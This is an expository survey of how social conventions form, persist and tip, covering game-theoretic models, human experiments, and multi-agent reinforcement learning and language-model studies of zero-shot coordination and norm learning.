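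Actual norms often last a long time and then change suddenly, a pattern that Young calls punctuated equilibrium. Foot binding lasted for many centuries in China, then almost disappeared within a generation. In the United States, retirements still clustered at 65 well into the 1990s, after much of the reason for retiring at that age had gone. Social Security originally encouraged people to retire at 65, but since the early 1960s expected benefits have been about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65. Such cases fit the theory, but they don't confirm that accumulated errors cause the sudden changes, since a new law or a political campaign could also cause them.

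Young's theory also implies that communities can settle on different norms by chance if they rarely interact with each other. In the United States, for instance, the standard treatment for certain medical conditions differs markedly between regions, even where the procedures cost about the same.

### Groups that had to name a face

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015) watched conventions form among strangers online. As Young describes the experiment, in each round two people saw a picture of a face and had 20 seconds to suggest a name for it. They earned a reward if they gave the same name and paid a small penalty otherwise. They could type any name, and afterwards they saw what their partner had typed. Everyone saw the same face for 25 rounds, in groups of 24 to 96 people. Participants didn't know how large the group was or who could meet whom.

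In some groups the researchers arranged people in a ring, and each person met only the four nearest. In a typical such group, five local names had emerged by the tenth round, with disputed borders between them. In other groups anyone could meet anyone. People there matched less often at first, but in a typical group one name was dominant by the tenth round and had replaced all the others by the twenty-fourth.

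A person in the middle of a local area almost always matched her partners, so she had no reason to try the name people used further along the ring. When anyone could meet anyone, no name was protected within an area, and each chance increase in one name's popularity made everyone slightly more likely to use it. The experiment is good evidence that people can create a shared convention without a leader or any view of the whole group. It can't test the predictions about risk dominance, because all names paid the same, and 25 rounds are too few to see errors overturn an established convention.

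A bargaining experiment by Edoardo Gallo (2014), which Young also describes, tested a more specific prediction of the theory. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computer program over 17 units. The buyer and the program each demanded a share, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than 17. The program gave the best response to a sample of the buyers' past demands 95 per cent of the time and otherwise made a random demand. Before each round, buyers saw a sample of the program's recent demands on the buyers they were connected to.

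If a buyer sees only two past demands, one unusually greedy demand can mislead him into asking for less, whereas a buyer who sees eight needs more evidence. The theory therefore predicts that a group does worse when some of its members are poorly informed. Gallo tested this by putting some groups in a star, where five of the six buyers saw only two demands each, and others in a network where everyone saw eight. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand, after 33 rounds on average. Over the last ten rounds, buyers in the better-informed network demanded about 10 per cent more, as predicted. Thirteen trials is a small number. Also, because Gallo programmed one side of the bargain to behave as the theory assumes, the results support only the theory's account of how the human buyers learned.

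### Which side of the road Europe drives on

*The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) uses driving sides to illustrate how a convention can spread across a continent, over a much longer period than a laboratory experiment can cover. In the eighteenth century, carriages kept left in many parts of Europe. In France, people on foot kept to the right, facing the carriages, so the left became associated with the privileged classes who rode in them. After the Revolution, keeping right seemed more democratic. Napoleon's armies adopted the new custom and took it to some of the countries they occupied.

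Keeping right then spread slowly, mostly from west to east. Portugal, whose only land border is with Spain, changed in the 1920s. Austria changed province by province, starting in the far west, and Vienna kept left until Germany annexed the country in 1938. Czechoslovakia and Hungary also gave in to German pressure around that time. Sweden was the last country in mainland Europe to change, in 1967.

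Neither side of the road is risk-dominant in the simple driving game, since both have a threshold of one half. But traffic from a neighbouring country can favour one side. Suppose that 30 per cent of the carriages on a border road come from a country that keeps right, and their drivers keep right here too. If two sevenths of the local carriages also keep right, half of all the carriages do (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5), and the remaining locals have no reason to prefer the left. Once they change, they put the same pressure on the next district.

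Countries also save money by driving on the same side of the road as their neighbours. Young compares this with matching railway gauges. New South Wales and Victoria had different gauges until fairly recently, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch at the border. Britain and Ireland still drive on the left, and neither has a land border with a country that drives on the right.

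The direction of the spread fits the theory well, but the way it happened fits less well. Governments decreed the later changes, some of them under occupation, whereas people in Young's model respond individually to what they see. The early customs are also less well documented than the later laws. The history is most useful as evidence that neighbouring conventions influence each other, and it provides little evidence on whether random errors can overturn a convention.

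### Tipping by a committed minority

People who deliberately refuse to follow a convention can overturn it much faster than random errors can. A committed minority is a group that keeps to one convention whatever the rest of the population does. In a game where two names for a face are equally good, a committed minority much smaller than half the population can overturn the convention, even though each person's threshold is one half, because people respond to the few others they happen to have met.

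Suppose a large population calls a face Anna, while a committed minority always calls it Beth. Everyone else uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If a share *x* of the population currently says Beth, the chance that at least two of three partners said it is 3*x*² − 2*x*³. With a committed share *c*, the new share of people saying Beth is therefore

*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³).

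When *c* is 10 per cent, a few ordinary people happen to meet two committed ones and switch, which makes others more likely to switch. The share of people saying Beth rises to one sixth and then stops, because as many people are switching back as are joining. When *c* is 12 per cent, more people are always joining than switching back, so the share rises until everyone says Beth. The threshold for *c* is one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

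If people go by their last eleven partners, a majority for Beth is much less likely to arise by chance, so the minority needs to be about 24 per cent of the population. As memory gets longer still, the required share approaches one half.

The size of the committed group needed to change a convention also depends on the payoffs. Suppose that everyone hunts hare except a committed group that always hunts stag, and that ordinary hunters choose based on what their last three partners did. Two stag hunters out of three are below the threshold of 3/4, so an ordinary hunter will switch to stag only if all three partners hunted stag. The committed group then has to be more than two thirds of the population to convert the rest. If everyone starts out hunting stag instead, one hare hunter among the last three partners is enough to make an ordinary hunter switch, and in a large population any committed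 share of hare hunters eventually converts the rest.

The best-known simulation of tipping, by Jierui Xie and colleagues (2011), used a game with two competing opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker states an opinion to a listener. A listener who doesn't hold that opinion adds it to the one they have. If the listener already holds it, both speaker and listener keep only that opinion. Committed agents never change their opinion, and everyone else starts with the other one.

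The committed group needed to be just under 10 per cent of the population for agreement to spread quickly. With a larger group, the time until everyone agreed grew only logarithmically with the size of the population, but with a smaller group it grew exponentially, so a large population practically never reached agreement. The threshold is low partly because an agent who holds both opinions states each half the time, and so starts to spread the new one before giving up the old.

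Centola, Baronchelli and two co-authors tested tipping on people in 2018, with ten online groups of 20 to 30. Participants played the naming game, in which they were paid for matching, until their group had settled on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, and varied their share of the group between roughly 15 and 35 per cent. Most of the other participants switched to the confederates' name when confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, but hardly anyone did when the share was smaller. Ten groups are too few to locate the threshold very precisely, but the result is close to what the researchers expected from their model, in which people choose a name based on what their last dozen or so partners used.

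People in these groups earned money only by matching, and they had no attachment to either name. In a laboratory experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021), people did care which option won. Participants' preferences gradually shifted against an established norm, so more and more of them would gain if everyone abandoned it. Anyone who abandoned it early incurred a penalty for being out of step. A model in which people change once enough others have done so predicted correctly, in 96 per cent of instances, whether a group would give up the harmful norm.

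Many groups kept the norm. They did so even when the participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. But most groups abandoned the norm when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change.

The 10 per cent and 25 per cent thresholds apply to different conditions, and neither holds for every society. The first comes from simulated agents that can hold both opinions at once, and the second from people who remember several rounds and risk nothing more than a failed match. Activists may need more than 25 per cent of a population to change a norm that people enforce with heavy sanctions.

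### Movement, memory and networks

The threshold also depends on how long one waits. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents on a grid, or on a network with mostly local links and a few long ones. Ordinary agents adopted whichever convention was more common among their neighbours over the current step and the past steps they could remember. Only committed agents could move, by swapping places with an ordinary neighbour. The researchers defined the threshold as the share of committed agents at which half the population would have the new convention by the end of a run.

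If the committed agents stayed put, they had to make up about 25 per cent of the population. Even a little movement cut this to roughly a tenth, because the same few agents could influence one neighbourhood after another. Longer memories raised the threshold, though each extra step remembered made less difference. When the committed agents moved on half of all steps, the threshold was about the same in runs of 200 steps without memory as in runs of 5,000 steps in which agents remembered the last ten steps. The number of agents had little effect.

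Given enough time, the committed minority usually converted everybody. Doubling its size made conversion nearly three times faster. Giving agents more neighbours usually sped up conversion too, but slowed it when committed agents were scarce and memories were long, because each ordinary agent then had a great many memories of the old convention.

The minority's success may depend heavily on the model's design. On a grid where each agent has four neighbours and no memory, a square block of converts can survive after the committed agents move on, because even a corner agent has two converted neighbours and doesn't switch when its neighbours are evenly split. Blocks of the old convention are just as stable, but no agents are committed to keeping them. If some agents were equally committed to the old convention, as people often are, the outcome would be much less certain.

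Shymanski and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Iacopini and co-authors, which found that the size of the minority needed for tipping depends on how people meet in groups as well as in pairs. These models are more useful for showing which conditions make tipping easier than for predicting the percentage at which a particular society will tip.

### One far-sighted person

Making sacrifices to change a large population's convention usually seems pointless for one person. According to a review quoted in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2021), most theories of learning assume that nobody will try, because each person in a large, anonymous population has a negligible effect on what others do later.

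Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, examined this assumption by adding a single rational player to a large population. The other members learned by a version of fictitious play, expecting future partners to act as their past partners had. Ellison found that the rational player sometimes has reason to accept losses now for later gains, because those she influences go on to influence others. But in games with two options, this contagion favours the risk-dominant convention.

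As a simplified example of this contagion, suppose a thousand people meet in random pairs every day. As before, matching on A is worth 3 and matching on B is worth 2, so A has a threshold of 2/5. Everyone remembers what their last two partners chose, and everyone chooses B. Then a newcomer, Rosa, starts choosing A every time. Her first partner remembers one A and one B. Since 1/2 is above the threshold, he chooses A for the next two days, and each person he meets on those days then does the same. The number of people choosing A on successive days, including Rosa, is 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 20, and nearly everyone chooses it by the eighteenth day.

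Over the first fourteen days, Rosa gets about 22 less than she would have by choosing B. She then gains up to 1 a day and makes up the loss by about day 40. In a population of a million, the change would take only about two weeks longer, because the number of people choosing A grows exponentially at first.

Rosa couldn't establish stag hunting this way. If everyone else hunts hare and remembers their last two partners, a hunter would have to meet two stag hunters in a row before switching to stag. Rosa is the only stag hunter, and in a large population almost nobody will meet her twice in a row. A lone hare hunter among stag hunters could easily destroy their convention, though she would have no reason to want to.

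Rosa would fail if people had longer memories, even when promoting the risk-dominant convention. If people went by their last ten partners, they would choose A only after four of the ten had chosen it, and she couldn't supply those four choices alone. She also has to know how the others learn and be patient enough to wait for the result. Ellison's finding therefore shows that one person can sometimes move a large population, but it gives little reason to expect that one usually can. The possibilities are less clear with more than two options. Schipper reports that Ellison also gave an example with three options, in which influencing the others may even work better in a larger population.

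In a village or a small profession, one person can change a norm more directly, especially if everybody watches what that person does. Young points out that religious leaders and village elders are well placed to set an example but may be among the least willing, because they have a lot to lose if nobody follows. Duelling persisted partly because it was entrenched among the upper classes. A gentleman who refused a challenge risked losing the standing that would have made his refusal influential.

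## How an artificial agent learns which convention is in force

Rosa could sometimes change the convention around her, but a newcomer usually does better to find out which convention is in force and follow it. Someone who moves to a country where people keep left can watch the traffic for a minute before driving. An artificial agent often learns to drive in a simulation, before it encounters the drivers it will share the road with, so it may learn to keep to the wrong side.

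Researchers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that bring a reward. If the task involves other agents, a common method is self-play, where the agent interacts only with copies of itself. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In two-player games like these, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an agent that has found an equilibrium. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium the agent found, though it matters a great deal in a coordination game.

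Suppose an agent happens to keep right 52 per cent of the time early in training. Its copies do too, so keeping right causes slightly fewer crashes than keeping left, and the agent learns to do it a little more. This makes keeping right more rewarding still, and eventually the agent always does it. In another training run, the agent starts at 48 per cent and ends up always keeping left. Human conventions reinforce themselves in much the same way, but here the choice of convention depends on chance differences in training.

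*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid each other by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Self-play teaches each robot to swerve, but to a random side, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Each robot would still perform flawlessly when tested with copies of itself. Researchers therefore also use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs. A much lower score in cross-play than in self-play is a sign of arbitrary conventions.

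### Adding a few observations to self-play

If the agent is going to join an existing group, a small sample of the group's behaviour may be enough to tell it which convention to learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, added such a sample to the training objective. In their method, each agent *i* adjusts its policy *πᵢ*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, so as to increase

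*Vᵢ*(*π*) + *λ* × Σ log *πᵢ*(*s*, *a*).

*Vᵢ*(*π*) is the reward the agent can expect in the simulation, given all the agents' policies. The sum runs over the observations, each of which pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the real group took in it. The number *λ* sets how much the observations count.

The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls. Suppose the agent has seen 20 cases of people keeping right, and *λ* is 1. The second term is about −0.2 if the agent would keep right with probability 0.99 in each case, and about −92 if that probability is 0.01. Expected reward is the same for both sides of the road, so the second term determines which side the agent learns to use. Twenty observations are far too few to teach an agent to drive, but it learns that through self-play. The observations are needed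 only to select one of the conventions that self-play could have reached without them.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved, for a simplified procedure with two agents, that observing a group's actions can help agents learn its convention. The agents start with arbitrary policies, except that they copy the group's action in every situation where they have an observation. They then take turns switching to the best response to each other. The proof assumes that this process always settles down and that the closer one agent's policy comes to a convention, the closer the other's best response comes to it too, a condition the paper calls Markov strategic complements. Under these assumptions, adding observations never leads the agents away from the group's convention if they would have found it anyway. If a starting policy would have led elsewhere, there is always some observation that would lead the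 agents to the group's convention instead.

Suppose two drivers meet at three bends and can't change sides in between, so each does best to keep to the side the other uses at most of the bends. If one starts with the policy left, left, right, the other's best response is to keep left throughout, and both end up on the left. One observation of the group keeping right at the first bend changes the starting policy to right, left, right, and both end up on the right. But if the starting policy is left at all three bends, the same observation changes it only to right, left, left, and both still end up on the left.

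Making the agents match the observations throughout training can create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. If five agents each earn a point for every other agent that matches them, and training forces one of them to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Letting *λ* shrink to zero during training avoids this, though a fixed *λ* of 1 caused no obvious problems in the experiments.

The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from three test games. In the first, ten agents moved around a grid and could see only what was nearby. Each earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. An agent did well with its training partners but worse among nine agents that had learned the other convention.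 With 20 observations, two for each agent, the new method learned the group's convention. Imitating the same observations without self-play did not produce a competent agent.

In the second game, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and could send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so a speaker and listener trained separately could hardly communicate. Imitation alone was enough for the speaker, who only had to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, who also had to learn to navigate. Listeners trained with both self-play and a fairly small number of observations did well.

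In the third game, a stag hunt, two agents on a grid could each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never settled on the convention of hunting stag, because going after the stag rarely earns a reward while one's partner is still learning. The researchers had to use different payoffs to train a partner that hunted stag. When they added a moderate number of observations of this behaviour to training, agents often learned to hunt stag in the original game, and did better on average than two agents trained together by self-play.

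The method assumes that the group has a stable convention. If 60 per cent of drivers keep right and 40 per cent keep left, the agent will probably learn to keep right, but it will still meet the 40 per cent who keep left. If the drivers who keep left all live in the north, the agent could adapt to both groups, but only if it knows where each observation was made. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) found that agents learn a language more easily when its speakers are more likely to use the same word for the same thing. An agent may therefore also find it harder to learn from a divided group.

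### Choosing what a stranger would also choose

Sometimes an agent has no group to observe because its partner is a stranger who has learned separately. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They earn a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

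Self-play always ends with both copies pulling the same 1-lever, since its reward of 1 is higher than the odd lever's 0.9. But the nine 1-levers differ only in their labels, which strangers may not share. If each stranger picks a 1-lever at random, they match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both pulled the odd lever.

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, finds the odd lever by changing whom the agent trains with. It chooses the joint policy *π* that maximises the average, over all relabellings *φ*, of

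*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²)).

*J* is the reward the two players earn together, *π*¹ and *π*² are their policies, and *φ* is a way of swapping labels that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, *φ* can shuffle the nine 1-levers but can't swap any of them with the odd lever. The policy "pull lever 3" scores 0.11 because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. "Pull the odd lever" stays the same under every relabelling and scores 0.9. It would still score higher than "pull lever 3" if the odd lever paid only 0.12.

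The odd lever works like a focal point, except that it stands out because of its payoff rather than what the strangers know about each other's culture. If I expect my partner to use Other-Play, I should pull the odd lever too, so the method is itself a kind of convention among the designers of agents.

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players score up to 25 points by building five coloured stacks in order, and three mistakes end the game. They can use a limited supply of hints to show a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Because hints are scarce, players benefit from conventions that give each hint extra meaning. Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so the researchers relabelled the colours at random during training. They trained 12 agents with each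 method and measured these average scores.

| Training method | With its own copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the extra task, agents predicted which of their own cards were safe to play or discard. The four methods performed practically the same when agents played with copies of themselves. In one mismatched pair, an agent trained by plain self-play hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood "play your second card".

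Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. Fifteen of the 20 scored higher with the Other-Play agent, and three scored lower. The sample is small, but the result is encouraging because the Other-Play agent had learned nothing about how people play.

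Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on the labels it shuffles. One Hanabi agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are swapped. Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem. Several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's standard. Suppose one of the 1-levers becomes a second odd lever, which pays 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. No relabelling can swap it with the 0.9 lever, because they pay out differently, but both pay 0.9 on average. Two agents could then use Other-Play correctly and still choose different levers. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they had formalised it, but the designers would have to agree on the rule in advance, and zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements.

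The two methods suit different situations. On a road where everyone keeps right, Other-Play can't help an agent choose a side, since swapping left and right leaves the game unchanged. It can at best find a cautious policy like slowing down. A few observations of other drivers would show the agent which side to use, but on an empty road there is nobody to observe. Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. These are obvious for Hanabi's colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard in general. The researchers got competitive results without using symmetries by training a series of agents at the same time, each learning to respond to the one below it.

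### Partners who have human conventions

Experienced Hanabi players have elaborate conventions, and more recent work has tested whether agents can adapt to them. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online community. Other researchers can use only 1,858 of these games to prepare their agents, which then play with the stand-ins. A team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

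| Method | Information about the players | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation of the players | 1,858 games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Self-play kept close to an imitation of the players | 1,858 games | 12.76 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | Description of their conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 |
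| Imitation alone | 1,858 games | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning, the most successful method, trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it takes each hint literally. A second agent then learns to interpret moves as if the first had made them, and each later agent does the same with the one before it. The fourth agent in the series scored 21.04. Its conventions develop from the literal meaning of hints, which probably makes them easier for others to share than conventions that arise by accident in self-play.

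The method in the table closest to Lerer and Peysakhovich's, which combines self-play with imitation, did slightly worse than Other-Play, which used no data about people. This is consistent with the traffic experiment, because twenty observations are enough to decide between left and right, but Hanabi players combine many conventions, and a small sample may contain too few examples of each. With data from all the games, the best response to an imitation of the players scored 22.59, nearly as much as the stand-ins scored with each other. An agent can evidently learn a group's conventions from data about the group, but Dizdarević and colleagues concluded that existing methods make poor use of small amounts. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on only 100 games, and none of these scores comes from playing with actual people.

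Games between people and AI agents show what happens when an agent doesn't share people's conventions. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compared how often the cards people played actually failed with how often they would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning. In games between people, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than expected, so the players were getting much more from the hints than their literal meaning.

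When people played with AI partners, the difference fell to 16.4 points on average, but it varied widely by partner. People took similar risks with three different agents, playing cards that should have failed about 40 per cent of the time. With an agent that chose its hints to prompt particular actions, only 14.4 per cent of the cards failed. With an agent that gave informative hints but didn't choose them to prompt actions, 34.4 per cent failed. People seem to have looked for a deeper meaning in both agents' hints, although only the first agent's hints had one. The measure doesn't isolate conventions perfectly, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards also reduces failures.

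Training an agent with many different partners doesn't necessarily prepare it for people. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that an agent that trains with many self-play partners in the lever game learns to pick a 1-lever at random, since that is the best response to them. In the Hanabi challenge, an agent trained with a varied population scored only 14.01. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, likewise argue that diverse partners often aren't enough. They report better results, including with people, from blocking parts of the environment during training so that the agent meets a wide range of partners who play suboptimally. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes another approach, in which the agent infers what its partner intends and changes its strategy to fit.

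### Language models that meet as strangers

Language models may do better because they have read so much about human conventions and already share a language, but sharing a language isn't always enough. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams of agents from separate training runs performed worse even when the agents had learned to base their messages on human language.

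Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. She can turn a light on or leave it off, at no cost, and Bob sees only the light. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also pay 5 to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal and they earn 5 for certain. (Either player can also end the game for a small reward.)

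Alice and Bob earn 10 if they both take the light being on to mean "cat", or both take it to mean "dog". Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If he always guesses, signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is at least 5 only when *p* is at least 3/4. Neither code is more natural than the other, so with a stranger *p* should be about one half, and Alice should remove the wall.

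Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted no inherent reason to prefer either code, then chose "on" for the cat because people usually did it that way. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural convention was "on" for the dog. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

When Hayler and colleagues raised Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of cases in which it removed the wall rose from 0 to 74 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol it rose only from 6 to 11 per cent, and GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 to 0.86. The models generally did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. In the remaining cases it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, as though its copy would know what it meant, but this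 signal carried no information.

The words in a game's description can give models a focal point that reinforcement learners usually can't use. In another game with two equally good codes, models that wrote programs to play it nearly always matched, because they all paired letters with numbers in alphabetical order. But translation can change alphabetical order, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Katze* comes after *Hund* in German. The words can also favor a different choice than the payoffs do. When one lever paid slightly more and another was marked with a big red arrow, some models chose the first and others the second, so they often failed to match.

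Models from different companies can sometimes understand each other's signals. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested this with a cooperative game in which one model signals to another in ordinary language. On a set of 30 items constructed so that each model always succeeded with its own copy, success rates between different models ranged from 53 to 83 per cent.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared instruction to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, meaning one they could replace with an equivalent. This is essentially Other-Play's principle. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged −0.75 in the cat and dog game when playing with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 had averaged 4.50. With the instruction, both removed the wall every time and earned 5. The instruction helped less when models wrote programs to play for them. In a game where one player had to cross a fragile bridge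 before the other, it could leave each player waiting for the other to go first.

The same instruction lowered scores in a ten-round version of the signalling game, where the players had time to establish a code. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 96 points out of 100, and GPT-5.2 about 83. With it, both took the safe option in every round and earned 50. Relying on an arbitrary code is unwise with a stranger one meets only once, but partners who meet repeatedly can learn a code from each other, and the instruction did not distinguish between the two cases.

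## Artificial agents that assume norms are shared

Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic agent needed only twenty observations to learn which side to keep to, because self-play would have taught it to keep to one side or the other anyway. Self-play is less useful for learning norms that go against self-interest. For example, if a robot picks fruit in an orchard where people leave each other's apples alone, practising with selfish copies of itself will probably teach it to take every apple it can reach. But if it sees people repeatedly walk past their neighbours' ripe apples, the best explanation may be that there is a rule against taking them.

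In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that each assume all the others follow one common set of rules while pursuing their own interests. The agents don't know what the rules are, but this assumption lets them apply what they learn from watching one agent to all the others. They also don't have to work out what everyone believes about everyone else's beliefs.

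### Inferring a rule from behaviour

The setting is a Markov game, in which everyone's actions at each step determine their rewards and the situation at the next step. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan added norms to it and called the result a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm *ν* is a function that takes everything an agent has done so far and returns 1 if the agent has broken the rule and 0 if not. Each agent starts with a probability for every candidate norm and revises it after each step:

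*P*′(*ν*) ∝ *π*(*a* | *s*, *ν*) × *P*(*ν*).

*P*(*ν*) is the agent's current probability that the others follow the norm, and *π*(*a* | *s*, *ν*) is the probability that they would take the actions *a* in situation *s* if they followed it. To estimate *π*, the agent assumes that the others choose by the logit rule, which means they usually do what is best for them, and that breaking a norm makes an action less attractive to them.

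Suppose taking an apple adds 1 to an agent's utility and breaking a rule against taking it subtracts 1. If there is no rule, an agent passing the apple will leave it with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27. If there is a rule, taking the apple and leaving it are equally attractive, so the probability is 0.5. Each apple left on the tree multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.5/0.27, or about 1.86. The agents began with a probability of 0.05 for each norm, and ten untouched apples in a row would raise it above 0.95. If somebody takes an apple, the odds fall by about a third, so occasional violations slow the learning but don't stop it.

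Learning that a rule exists doesn't give an agent a reason to obey it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan supplied the reason by subtracting a violation cost from the agent's ordinary reward *R*:

*R*′ = *R* − Σ *P*(*ν*) × *C*(*ν*) × *ν*(*h*).

Here *h* is what the agent has done, *C*(*ν*) is how much it minds breaking the norm *ν*, and the sum runs over all the candidate norms. If an apple is worth 1 and *C* is 2, taking it has a net value of 1 − 2*P*, so the agent should leave it when *P* is above 1/2. *C* corresponds to Nora's guilt in the shared kitchen, where the threshold was 1/*k*.

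Planning becomes difficult when an agent is uncertain about many norms. The experiments used 68 candidate norms, which can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore tried two shortcuts. With *thresholding*, an agent fully obeys every norm whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. With *sampling*, it randomly draws a set of norms according to their probabilities every 10 or 15 steps and obeys it until the next draw, so it obeys a norm with a probability of 0.3 in about 30 per cent of the periods. Thresholding is steadier, but sampling lets agents try out norms they aren't sure of.

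### Learning five norms and imagining others

The researchers tested the agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Every agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The 68 candidate norms include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's land, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. An agent with an obligation to fulfil stops collecting apples until it has done so.

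In the main experiment, a learner that used thresholding spent 300 steps among three experienced agents who practised five of the norms. Each condition had 13 runs. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measured recall, the share of the practised norms that the learner had accepted, and precision, the share of its accepted norms that anyone practised.

| Steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
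| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had typically accepted about four of the five real norms, but also around nine that nobody was following. This over-learning got worse over time.

Some of the mistakes were harmless. Anyone who cleans the river whenever it is at least 30 per cent polluted also cleans it whenever it is at least 40 per cent polluted, so a learner that accepts both rules behaves the same as one that accepts only the stricter rule. A better learner would recognise that one rule already explains the cleaning and stop counting it as evidence for the other. These agents couldn't do this because they updated the probability of each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable.

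Other mistakes could do damage. Learners sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The cleaner kept the river from getting that dirty, so the others never had occasion to break the supposed rule. An agent that obeyed it would stand still when somebody most needed to walk to the river and clean it.

The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples. After 300 steps, its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the learner counted these failures as evidence that the obligation didn't exist. People don't usually reason this way; if a friend runs after a bus and misses it, we don't conclude that he never meant to catch it.

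Groups with the five norms collected more apples than groups without any, and far fewer of their fields dried out. The norm of cleaning the river helped a lot, but the norm against picking apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because it saved apples for later that agents could have eaten immediately.

### New generations and new norms

A norm can outlive the agents who first practised it only if newcomers learn it before their teachers are gone. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan simulated six agents, two in each role, with staggered ages. When an agent died, a newcomer with almost no belief in any norm replaced it. Three of the original six knew the norms, and all of them used sampling.

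The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations often died out even when agents lived for 600. A newcomer could learn a prohibition from five other agents, but a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner.

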